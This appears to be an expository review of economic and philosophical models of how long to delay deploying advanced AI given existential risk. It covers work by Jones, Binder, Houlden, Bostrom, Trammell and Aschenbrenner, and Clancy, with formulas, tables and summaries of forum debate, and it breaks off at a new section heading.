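The threshold is this low mainly because ordinary life is already good, so the planner loses little by waiting. If life before deployment were worth nothing, the threshold would be 17 percent.

In *The AI Dilemma*, a planner with a gamma of 2 must choose between deploying now and never deploying, and so accepts a risk of up to 7.1 percent in exchange for infinite consumption. If the risk instead falls by 10 percent a year, nearly the same planner should wait until it reaches 2.5 percent. A technology with a 5 percent risk is therefore worth deploying if the risk is fixed, but worth postponing if the risk is falling at this rate.

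### What changes the threshold

The table applies the rule under different assumptions. The last column shows how long the planner waits if the deployment risk starts at 10 percent and income grows by 2 percent a year in the meantime.

| Assumptions | p* at today's income | p* at twice today's income | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma of 2, utility at its bound after deployment | 2.5% | 1.2% | 17 |
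| Gamma of 3, utility at its bound after deployment | 1.3% | 0.3% | 34 |
| Log utility, consumption 50 times today's after deployment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4 |
| Gamma of 2, and the AI also ends the background hazard | 3.2% | 2.0% | 13 |
| Gamma of 2, and the AI also cuts mortality by half a percentage point | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5 |

With log utility, raising consumption to 50 times today's level raises the utility of a year from 6 to 9.9, so the planner has much more to gain from deployment and waits only four years. Longer lives shorten the wait almost as much. The last row treats mortality as Jones does, so lowering the death rate by half a percentage point lowers the effective discount rate by the same amount. That row therefore has the same weakness as his calculation, which counts a growing population as proportionally better.

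*The Economics of p(doom)* warns that the gamma that describes one person's consumption choices may not describe how much existential risk humanity should accept. Here, the best delay differs by thirty years between a gamma of 1 and a gamma of 3.

The best date also depends on the discount rate. In the first row, a rate of 1 percent lowers p* to 1.4 percent and lengthens the wait to 24 years, while a rate of 5 percent raises p* to 4.8 percent and shortens the wait to nine years. A planner who counted only people now alive would also have to account for how many of them die before the benefits arrive.

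Rising income explains only a small part of the delay when gamma is 2. If income stayed at today's level, the planner would wait 14 years for the risk to fall from 10 to 2.5 percent. Growth lowers the threshold during the wait, which adds about three and a half years. When gamma is 3, growth has a larger effect, lengthening the wait from 20 years to 34.

### Whether safety can catch up with rising stakes

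The threshold p* also falls during the wait, because income is growing. If utility reaches its bound after deployment and the background hazard continues, the rule simplifies to

p* = (r + d)/(r + d + L) · (1 − u/ū),

where ū is the upper bound on utility. The last factor measures how far ordinary life still falls short of the best possible life. It shrinks in proportion to c^(1−γ), so if consumption grows at rate g, p* falls at a rate of (γ − 1)·g.

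Safety therefore catches up only if

L > (γ − 1)·g.

With growth of 2 percent a year, the threshold falls by 2 percent a year if gamma is 2 and by 4 percent if gamma is 3, the same rates as Jones's cutoff for a singularity. If the deployment risk falls more slowly than the threshold, a planner who starts by waiting never deploys.

The next table shows what this means for a gamma of 2 and a starting risk of 10 percent.

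| Annual fall in deployment risk (L) | Years of waiting | Risk at deployment | Welfare compared with deploying at once | Welfare compared with never deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 1.1% | +7.2% | +4.1% |
| 10% | 17 | 1.7% | +5.6% | +2.6% |
| 5% | 29 | 2.4% | +4.0% | +1.0% |
| 3% | 53 | 2.0% | +3.2% | +0.2% |
| 2% or less | never deploys | – | +3.0% | 0 |

At a starting risk of 10 percent, abandoning the technology is better than deploying it immediately. Most of the gain from waiting comes from avoiding immediate deployment if safety progress is slow. When L is 3 percent, the planner waits 53 years for a benefit so small that abandoning the technology would be nearly as good.

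Faster growth during the wait raises the stakes more quickly, so the planner waits longer. If society could grow by 5 percent a year with the safer AI it already had, the planner in the second row would wait 28 years instead of 17. At 10 percent growth, that planner would never deploy the dangerous system, but would still be better off than one who waits in a slow economy, because the safer AI supplies most of what the dangerous one offers.

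The condition depends on what the technology does besides raising consumption. If the AI ends the background hazard, p* never falls below 0.8 percent however rich people become, because ordinary growth cannot provide that protection. If it cuts mortality by half a percentage point, p* never falls below 4.1 percent. In both cases, a planner eventually deploys if research can bring the risk below that level, even slowly. The prediction that a rich society will permanently reject a slowly improving technology therefore applies only to technologies whose main benefit is more consumption.

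### Safety progress has to be paid for

The formula does not explain why L should be positive. A technology does not become safer just because nobody uses it, and Houlden cautions that a pause affects the danger only if it comes with safety investment. If the planner in the example waits a year without funding research and then deploys at the same 10 percent risk, expected welfare falls by about 0.1 percent.

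If a year of productive research lowers the deployment risk from 10 to 9 percent, and the planner then continues to wait until the best date, welfare rises by as much as it would from a gain of 0.4 in this year's utility. People should be willing to give up more than a quarter of one year's consumption to avoid losing that year of research. The benefit is large because research done now lowers the risk at every later date.

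Assuming that research is free therefore barely affects the timing. If safety work took 1 percent of consumption throughout the wait, p* at today's income would rise by less than 0.03 percentage points. The timing depends more on whether the money and talent produce an L of 10 percent, which is only an assumption.

The benefit of a pause depends on how people use it as well as how long it lasts. In Gan's model, devoting a larger share of computing power to safety during a pause increases the knowledge gained each month, and therefore the benefit of waiting, provided that dedicated computing power contributes to learning. A developer that stopped releasing products but kept its safety team the same size might gain very little from the delay.

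### If safety progress is uneven

The rule assumes that the risk falls by the same percentage every year. Researchers could instead solve the easiest problems first, so that L starts high and then declines. The planner should then deploy earlier, because further waiting does less to reduce the remaining risk. For example, if 1 percentage point of the risk can never be removed, p* at today's income rises from 2.5 to 3.3 percent.

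Progress could also start slowly. Suppose a safe deployment requires solving four separate problems, and the chance of failing at each is 50 percent today and halves every ten years. The chance of solving all four is 6 percent today, 32 percent after ten years, 59 percent after twenty and 77 percent after thirty, so the second decade of research raises it slightly more than the first.

The total risk falls by slightly less than 2 percent a year at the start, but the rate later rises to nearly 7 percent, once most of the problems are close to a solution and each further improvement makes overall success much more likely. If gamma is 2 and growth is 2 percent, the initial rate is too slow for safety to catch up, so a planner who projected it forward would mistakenly give up the technology. Disappointing results from a short pause are therefore weak evidence that a longer one would fail. The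 same results would appear if the problems had no solution, and this uncertainty can be a separate reason to wait and learn.

Sudden advances cause a different problem when the decision-maker cares about something narrower than humanity's survival. In the survival model, a government that fears a nuclear attack might put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. With an L of 10 percent, it would deploy at a risk of 9 percent, while a planner acting for humanity would wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

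In such a case a new safety method can do harm. Suppose the deployment risk is 12 percent and a breakthrough in five years will lower it to 2 percent. The government waits, because waiting gives it a 93 percent chance of survival and deploying now gives it only 88 percent. Then somebody publishes a partial fix that halves today's risk to 6 percent but doesn't change the 2 percent risk after the breakthrough. The government now does better by deploying at once, which raises humanity's total risk from about 2.5 percent to 6 percent. The fix does harm only because progress comes in jumps. If the risk fell smoothly, the government would deploy once it reached 9 percent, and any method that brought the risk below that would help.

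### Pauses before using an AI that can be switched off

Houlden studies delay in his extension of Jones's first model. In this version, the economy grows 2 percent a year when the AI is off and 30 percent when it is on. The hazard is 1 percent for each year of use, and a six-month pause lowers it to 0.95 or 0.9 percent.

In his results, the pause's effect on discounted welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. Pausing raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger cut in the hazard.

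Curvature matters so much because it determines how long the planner uses the AI. With log utility and a discount rate of 2 percent, the planner runs it for 70 years, so a lower annual hazard reduces the risk in each of those years. With a gamma of 2, the planner shuts it down after about two and a half years and faces a total risk of 2.4 percent, so cutting that risk by a twentieth makes little difference.

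The small losses at higher curvature may not be robust. A recalculation based on Houlden's description of the set-up, with a gamma of 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and the smaller cut in the hazard, gives a gain of about 0.07 percent. Minor differences in the assumptions or the code can change the sign of effects this small.

Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of delay. His original results suggested that a planner with high curvature should not pause at all. In August 2025 he reported that his code had found local optima, which are better than similar plans but may not be the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

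In a direct calculation with a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause for a planner with a gamma of 2 is a little over 14 years. By then the hazard is below 0.25 percent a year. The planner then runs the safer AI for about six years and accepts a total risk of about 1.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent without the pause. The pause raises welfare by about 1 percent. With a gamma of 3, the best pause is about as long but raises welfare by only 0.2 percent.

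Whether the planner pauses at all matters much more than the exact length of the pause. With a gamma of 2, a five-year pause achieves about three fifths of the possible gain, and a ten-year pause achieves more than nine tenths.

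## How the answer depends on whose lives are counted

The timing rules in the previous section add up welfare regardless of who receives it. To a planner who cares about everyone who might ever live, a thirty-year wait is short, since nearly all of those people would be born after it. But many of the people alive today would die during it. Philosophers call the planner's view impersonal, and they call a view that counts only the interests of existing people person-affecting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered delay from both views, in papers published 23 years apart. The best waiting times under the two views can differ by decades.

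### Counting everyone who might ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should put safety ahead of speed. Very advanced technology could support an enormous population living happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay means that many such lives are never lived. Even so, a delay removes only a small part of the future that an existential catastrophe would remove entirely.

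Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years with a constant population. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would then save ten million years of flourishing on average, so it would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. For a given reduction in risk, the longest worthwhile delay depends on how long the future lasts and not on the size of the population, because a larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion.

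The argument also depends on counting welfare equally whenever it occurs. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, the same billion years are worth only fifty years of present welfare, and one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about six months. Someone who thinks nobody loses anything when a possible person is never born will reject the argument at any discount rate. The wait must also be nearly safe. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about as much as the extra percentage point of safety raises it.

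Binder's survival model, from the previous section, gives the length of the delay under this outlook. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and a deployment risk of 20 percent falls by a tenth each year, the planner waits about 29 years, until the risk is just below 1 percent.

### Counting only people alive now

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of his conclusion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) examines their position in detail, and the modification is large. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that learned to reverse ageing could save those still alive by then. Bostrom therefore compares deployment to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

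His simplest calculation allows only two options, deploying at once or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they would have about 1,400. With a deployment risk of p, deploying raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

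If the risk is falling, waiting may be better still. Without discounting, Bostrom's planner waits until the deployment risk reaches

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + L),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before deployment (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and L is the speed of safety progress. This is nearly Binder's rule, d/(d + L), with ordinary death in place of the background hazard. Ordinary death is 25 times as likely as a background hazard of 0.1 percent, so the threshold rises from about 1 percent to 19 percent. A planner who starts at a risk of 20 percent now waits eight months instead of 29 years.

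As safety progress gets faster, the planner's wait first lengthens and then shortens. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the planner deploys at once if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting would reduce it too little. The planner waits 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and less than two years if it falls by 90 percent.

The model's death rate is too high for short waits. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year implies about 200 million deaths next year, whereas the actual 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million, or about 0.8 percent of the population. Most people are decades away from a high risk of dying. With a death rate of 1 percent, which allows for some ageing of today's population, the eight-month wait lengthens to almost nine years. Much of the case for haste in this version therefore comes from the simplified death rate.

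### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds three features one at a time. He discounts future years at 3 percent, makes life after deployment twice as good as life now, and lets each extra year count for less than the one before. The table gives his waiting times for three combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress. The last column, which follows from his formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if the risk never falls.

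| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress | Limit if risk never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years | 97% |
| Discounting added | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years | 44% |
| Better life also added | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years | 72% |
| Diminishing value also added | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years | 61% |

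If the starting risk is 5 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the planner deploys at once in all four versions.

Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. Success is then less than twice as good as never deploying, instead of 35 times as good, and the 97 percent limit falls to 44 percent.

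A better life after deployment shortens the wait, but only up to a point. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, a planner facing a risk above 34 percent would not deploy immediately even for an infinitely good future, because waiting makes them more likely to reach it. Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. If deployment only lengthens life, a more impatient planner waits longer. If it also makes life twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait in the second column from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

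Bostrom models diminishing value with a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics. It applies to the length and quality of a whole life, unlike the gamma of earlier sections, which applies to consumption. With this curvature, doubling the combined total of length and quality makes a life 67 percent better instead of 100 percent better. This makes the planner more cautious and lengthens the wait, most noticeably when the wait would otherwise be short.

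The planner is still quite willing to take risks. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His planner also refuses that bet, but would accept it if winning multiplied the remaining life by slightly more than 2.5. The estimates behind the 0.26 come from choices about lives of ordinary length, so applying them to lives of 1,400 years is a big extrapolation.

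Even after waiting, the planner in the second column deploys with a 21 percent chance of killing everyone. The mortality problem still matters here, though less than in the simplest version. With a death rate of 1 percent, the 6.7-year wait in the third row becomes about ten years.

### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

In these models safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once an AI ready for deployment exists, because researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. He expects diminishing returns after this "safety windfall", as researchers run out of easy problems.

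In one of his scenarios, the capability already exists. The risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. It drops by almost half in the first 1.3 years, but by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five. The best pause therefore tends to end when one of these periods ends. It lasts 0.3 years if the starting risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more.

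Bostrom also considers a capability that is five years away, with risk falling by 5 percent a year until the capability arrives. If the planner could speed up development without limit, and the starting risk were 20 or 50 percent, the best plan would be to reach the capability at once and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Deployment would come 3.7 years earlier than without any acceleration or pause.

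The advice depends on the assumed rates of progress. If access to the finished system did not speed up safety research, hurrying to build it would have no safety benefit. The planner might still hurry to save lives, but would have less reason to schedule the pause at the end.

### Old and young, poor and rich

People alive today would prefer different delays, depending on how many years they have left. Under the undiscounted rule, with a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, a person with ten years left would want to wait about four months, while a person with sixty years left would want to wait almost 13 years.

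People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success. Bostrom concludes that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, should deploy earlier, though he does not calculate how much earlier. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

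This argument assumes that the benefits reach the worst off. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagines that only 3,000 billionaires receive the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the poor would have shared the risk without benefiting.

Some people think that about seventy years make a full life and that later years add little. Giving priority to the worst off would then favour a longer delay, because the young would have the most to lose and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which a successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

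### Whether people care only about the living

The main objection in the forum discussion is that existing people care about more than their own years of life. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out that they also want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues that Bostrom's choice of ethical view determines the answer in advance. He writes that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

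Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view is not his overall position but one member of a "moral parliament", a way of handling moral uncertainty in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision. He adds that care for children favours delay but care for ageing parents favours speed, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. A commenter who shares some of his sympathies cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He expects almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive could live out their lives happily.

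The point about parents and children balances some living people against others, so it doesn't answer Habryka. If people alive today want humanity to continue, a planner who serves their interests should include that wish, and even a modest version of it changes the date a great deal. Another commenter recalculated the undiscounted model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the chance of extinction at deployment falls from about 19 to 6 percent. (The same commenter found an error in Bostrom's table for this model. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

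In this model, the eight-month wait is best only if people give almost no weight to humanity's future, so the person-affecting case for speed is fragile.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Delay leads to so many deaths in these models because they assume that only superintelligence can stop people from ageing. Ordinary medicine or more limited AI might achieve some of the same gains, which would make a longer wait easier to justify. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would now.

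He also recalculates the pause after the capability arrives, assuming that the death rate has already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence. If the capability exists today and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 percent as well raises it to 14.9 years.

Critics reply that he calculates what such a breakthrough would change but never estimates how likely it is. In his main results, he in effect gives it a probability of zero. Several critics also mention cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, which would make dying during a delay less final.

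Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would justify a longer delay. He thinks existing methods of preservation have a decent chance of working but notes that hardly anyone uses them. Longevity medicine would be easier to spread, though it has advanced slowly so far. If AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, he thinks that would be another reason to pause late rather than early. His answer is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, and even a moderate chance of much longer lives would matter over a delay of several decades.

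### Consent, and the difference between breaking even and accepting a risk

Kulveit objects that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's consent, since a utilitarian planner decides for everyone whether and when to operate. Other critics add that a failed operation kills one patient, whereas a failed AI deployment would also kill people who had refused the risk. Bostrom answers that a patient can use an analysis of the trade-offs and still make the final decision, and that his analysis leaves open who should decide about AI. The analysis can therefore help someone judge whether the gamble is in their interest, but it cannot give anyone the right to impose the gamble on people who judge differently. Such disagreement would be common even among people who agreed on every probability, as the gap between the person with ten years left and the person with sixty shows.

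Critics also object to the 97 percent figure. Bostrom notes that the deployment risk can be read as the expected share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone does. Killing slightly less than 97 percent of humanity for certain would then be acceptable under the simple model if it let the rest live for 1,400 years. One critic thinks almost everyone would find that horrifying, and argues that a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

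Bostrom replies that the figure marks only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. The simple model ignores fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, and there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing a technology to proceed. His defence is mathematically sound, but he is partly responsible for the confusion because his table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

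Even for someone who cares only about life expectancy, deploying AI at once can be better than never deploying it but much worse than waiting. At a starting risk of 95 percent, deploying at once gives an average of 70 more years of life, compared with 40 without AI. But if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting about 15 years raises the average to almost 790.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and many of his results favour waiting. For example, with a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the recommended delay is more than six years in every version in the table.

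## Whether the world is safe while it waits

In Binder's model and its extension, the background hazard is assumed to stay at 0.1 percent a year however long the planner waits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner challenge the idea behind that assumption. If new technology would have made the world safer, delaying it prolongs dangers it would have ended, and waiting is worse than those calculations suggest.

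How much risk waiting adds depends on the kind of danger. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk. They carry some chance of war every year they exist, so twice as many years bring twice the cumulative risk. A laboratory's first experiment with a new virus poses a transition risk. The danger is over once the experiment has ended safely, and postponing it for ten years doesn't change the risk unless somebody uses those years to make the experiment safer. Bostrom compares transition risk to drawing balls from an urn in which some of the balls might destroy civilisation.

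One technology can carry both kinds of risk. Switching on a powerful AI for the first time is a transition, but if the AI can help people build weapons, that danger lasts as long as they have access to it.

### Why faster progress can lower the total risk

Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The later paper with Trammell derives this claim from a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk is then

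X = ∫ δ(A) · (1/speed) dA,

where speed is the rate at which technology passes through level A. Each level adds its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there. Ten years at a hazard of 0.2 percent add 0.02 to cumulative risk, and passing through the same level in five years adds 0.01. Since society has to cross every level anyway, moving faster lowers the total.

Acceleration can still raise the hazard next year, because a more dangerous level of technology arrives sooner. It improves the chance of long-run survival only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. Otherwise, that chance is zero with or without a temporary acceleration.

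Permanent stagnation fixes the hazard at a positive level, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough resets one of them would presumably end in disaster. With the values used in their simulation, catastrophe is also certain if growth continues forever but slows to 1 percent after 500 years and 0.5 percent after 1,000.

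Their main numerical example is a sudden leap in 2024 that raises technology by 22 percent, the equivalent of ten years of growth. Society skips a decade in which the hazard would have climbed from 0.10 to 0.12 percent a year. Cumulative risk falls by

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1)/0.02 = 0.011,

which raises the chance of surviving forever from 65 percent by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for ten years of progress. Halting all technology for ten years would do about as much harm, since it adds ten years at a 0.1 percent annual risk. Counting only survival, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the deployment risk of a single dangerous technology by slightly more than one percentage point.

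The harm from permanent stagnation also takes a long time to appear, because growth in the simulation first leads through a more dangerous period. Until about 2290, a society frozen at its 2024 level would have a better chance of still being alive than a growing one, by a rough calculation from the same equations. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. The objection is correct for somebody who cares mainly about the next two centuries. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

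The policy model described earlier strengthens the case for speed in two ways. Faster growth brings forward the time when people are rich enough to give up a lot for safety. The prospect of a better future also makes the planner more careful now.

These benefits depend on a gamma above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if gamma is lower, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. With a gamma of 0.5, a society would last about 200 years on average at the long-run hazard of 0.5 percent a year, whereas one frozen at 0.1 percent would last about 1,000.

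### When the danger comes from each new step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power z. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^z but halves the time a given amount of progress takes, so that progress carries 2^(z−1) times as much risk.

| z | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total risk over the same progress |
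|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | unchanged | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

When z is 1, an experiment is equally risky however many others run at the same time. Jones assumes this in both the Russian roulette model and the AI model. When z is above 1, experiments are more dangerous together than in sequence, perhaps because nobody can use the results of one to make the next safer. Slower progress is then safer. Stopping completely is safest whenever new steps are the only danger, because society avoids the risk of every later step.

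Even when z is 1, speed affects when a catastrophe happens. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if all progress came a year earlier. If humanity's end stayed at the same date, people would trade a year at today's level of development for an extra year at the highest level they will ever reach. If the end also came a year earlier, they would lose a year. Nobody knows which case applies, so Ord suggests focusing on which kinds of progress come first instead of speeding up everything.

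A planner who can respond to the danger changes these results. Faster progress raises the hazard, which makes safety measures more valuable, so the planner gives up more consumption for them. Once the planner has started making such sacrifices, the total risk over a stretch of progress is proportional to

speed^(z(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) − 1),

where β is again how strongly the hazard responds to those sacrifices. Faster progress is therefore safer as long as

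z < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

If beta is 2, the boundary is 5 when gamma is 1.5, 3 when gamma is 2, and 2 when gamma is 3. If z and gamma are both 2, doubling the speed lowers the total risk by about a fifth, whereas without a policy response it would double the risk.

The boundary falls as gamma rises because a planner with a high gamma finds each further cut in consumption much more painful, and so adds less protection when progress speeds up. A high gamma, which makes a planner cautious about AI, therefore also makes slower progress more likely to be the safer choice.

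The boundary stays at 1 until the planner starts making sacrifices, which happens in about 2049 in the simulation. The formula also applies only to brief accelerations, and it assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a virus that escapes from any laboratory, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy. Testing every new AI model before release is more like the equipment, so the higher boundary may not apply to it.

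### The safest speed

Real technology carries both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimises total risk, and conclude that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so a planner has no reason to go slower.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces a passage from this version that explains why. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk but reduces state risk, so the safest rate can be finite. But the safest rate is never zero as long as there is any state risk.

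A simple example shows how far the safest rate could be from today's. Suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year, transition risk is 1 percent a year at today's speed, and z is 2. One year's worth of progress at today's speed then carries a risk of 1.1 percent. At a third of that speed the same progress takes three years and carries about 0.3 percent of each kind of risk, or 0.6 percent in total. At a tenth of today's speed the total is back at 1.1 percent, because society spends ten years exposed to the state risk. For a z of 2, the general formula is

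safest speed = today's speed × √(state risk / transition risk),

with both risks measured at today's speed. Here that is about a third of today's speed. If transition risk were only 0.01 percent a year, it would be about three times today's speed.

So even if the safest speed is above zero, progress today could be much too fast. But 2PM, a business publication, concludes from the paper that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. That would follow only if progress today were slower than the safest speed, and the passages 2PM quotes contain no estimate of either speed.

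### Slowing everything or holding back one technology

These results concern a change in the pace of all technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "sector-neutral". They point out that society can often speed up or delay particular technologies. Supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than any change in the general pace of research.

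They also say that their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their policy model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. The Faster, please! newsletter post *AI acceleration* uses the 2024 version of the paper to argue that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk, but the paper's result doesn't support that conclusion.

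Recent proposals for delay mostly concern AI. According to Semafor's *View*, a 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project, a research group, would have the United States and China pause frontier AI research for a couple of years. Companies could still build data centres and use existing AI systems, and vaccine research and medicine would continue.

The only loss from such a pause is the protection the delayed technology would have provided. If a new AI would halve a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a five-year delay adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Lowering the AI's deployment risk from 5 to 4 percent would more than offset that. The loss is greater if AI would supply most of the progress in other fields, because holding back AI is then almost the same as slowing progress everywhere.

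Holding back one technology may also be hard. Clancy cites a 1955 article by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them for long. Von Neumann thought secrecy might work for five years at most, though Clancy thinks even a few years could be worth having.

*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post on the assumption that freezing technology would also freeze society, describes the choice as one between different risks. Someone can accept that stagnation is dangerous and still think it is safer to develop protective technologies first, or even to stop, than to accelerate.

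### Whether pausing science would pay

Clancy applies the question to science as a whole, using forecasts instead of an assumed hazard function. The main danger in the model is that scientific progress will soon allow more people to engineer deadly viruses. Faster science brings income and health benefits sooner, but also a period of higher risk, and a pause delays both. Clancy compares the two effects to find how large the danger must be before faster science lowers welfare.

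The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions, and half were experts in the relevant fields. They made predictions, discussed them in groups and then revised them. The table gives their median final forecasts of the chance that a pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years.

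| Pathogen and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

If the new dangers cannot end civilisation, faster science is worthwhile as long as they raise annual mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points, or about 12 million extra deaths a year. Clancy argues that the tournament's forecasts are far below this level, and finds that the conclusion holds under different assumptions about when the danger begins. In the preferred version of the model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. On these assumptions, pausing science would be a serious mistake.

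The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, under the experts' figures, faster science is undesirable for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, which means a discount rate below 1 percent if welfare is constant. Multiplying that threshold by 140 gives 14,000 years or more under the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the decision depends on which group is right, and they still disagreed after dozens of hours of work and discussion.

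The experts' forecasts also suggest that the danger may be temporary. They imply that the risk of a major engineered pandemic is about 0.36 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 but only 0.05 percent a year afterwards. If progress causes that fall, speeding through the dangerous decades could be better than pausing before them. But the implied risk from non-engineered pathogens also falls, from about 0.2 to 0.07 percent a year. Better medicine could explain both falls, and so could the difficulty of judging risks many decades ahead.

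The calculation has little bearing on a pause in AI. Clancy leaves out AI risk partly because company laboratories drive AI progress, and faster academic science would affect them less. In one of Clancy's scenarios, AI provides defences against engineered viruses by a certain date regardless of what biologists do, so faster biology would give terrorists new weapons before those defences exist.

### When safety measures arrive late

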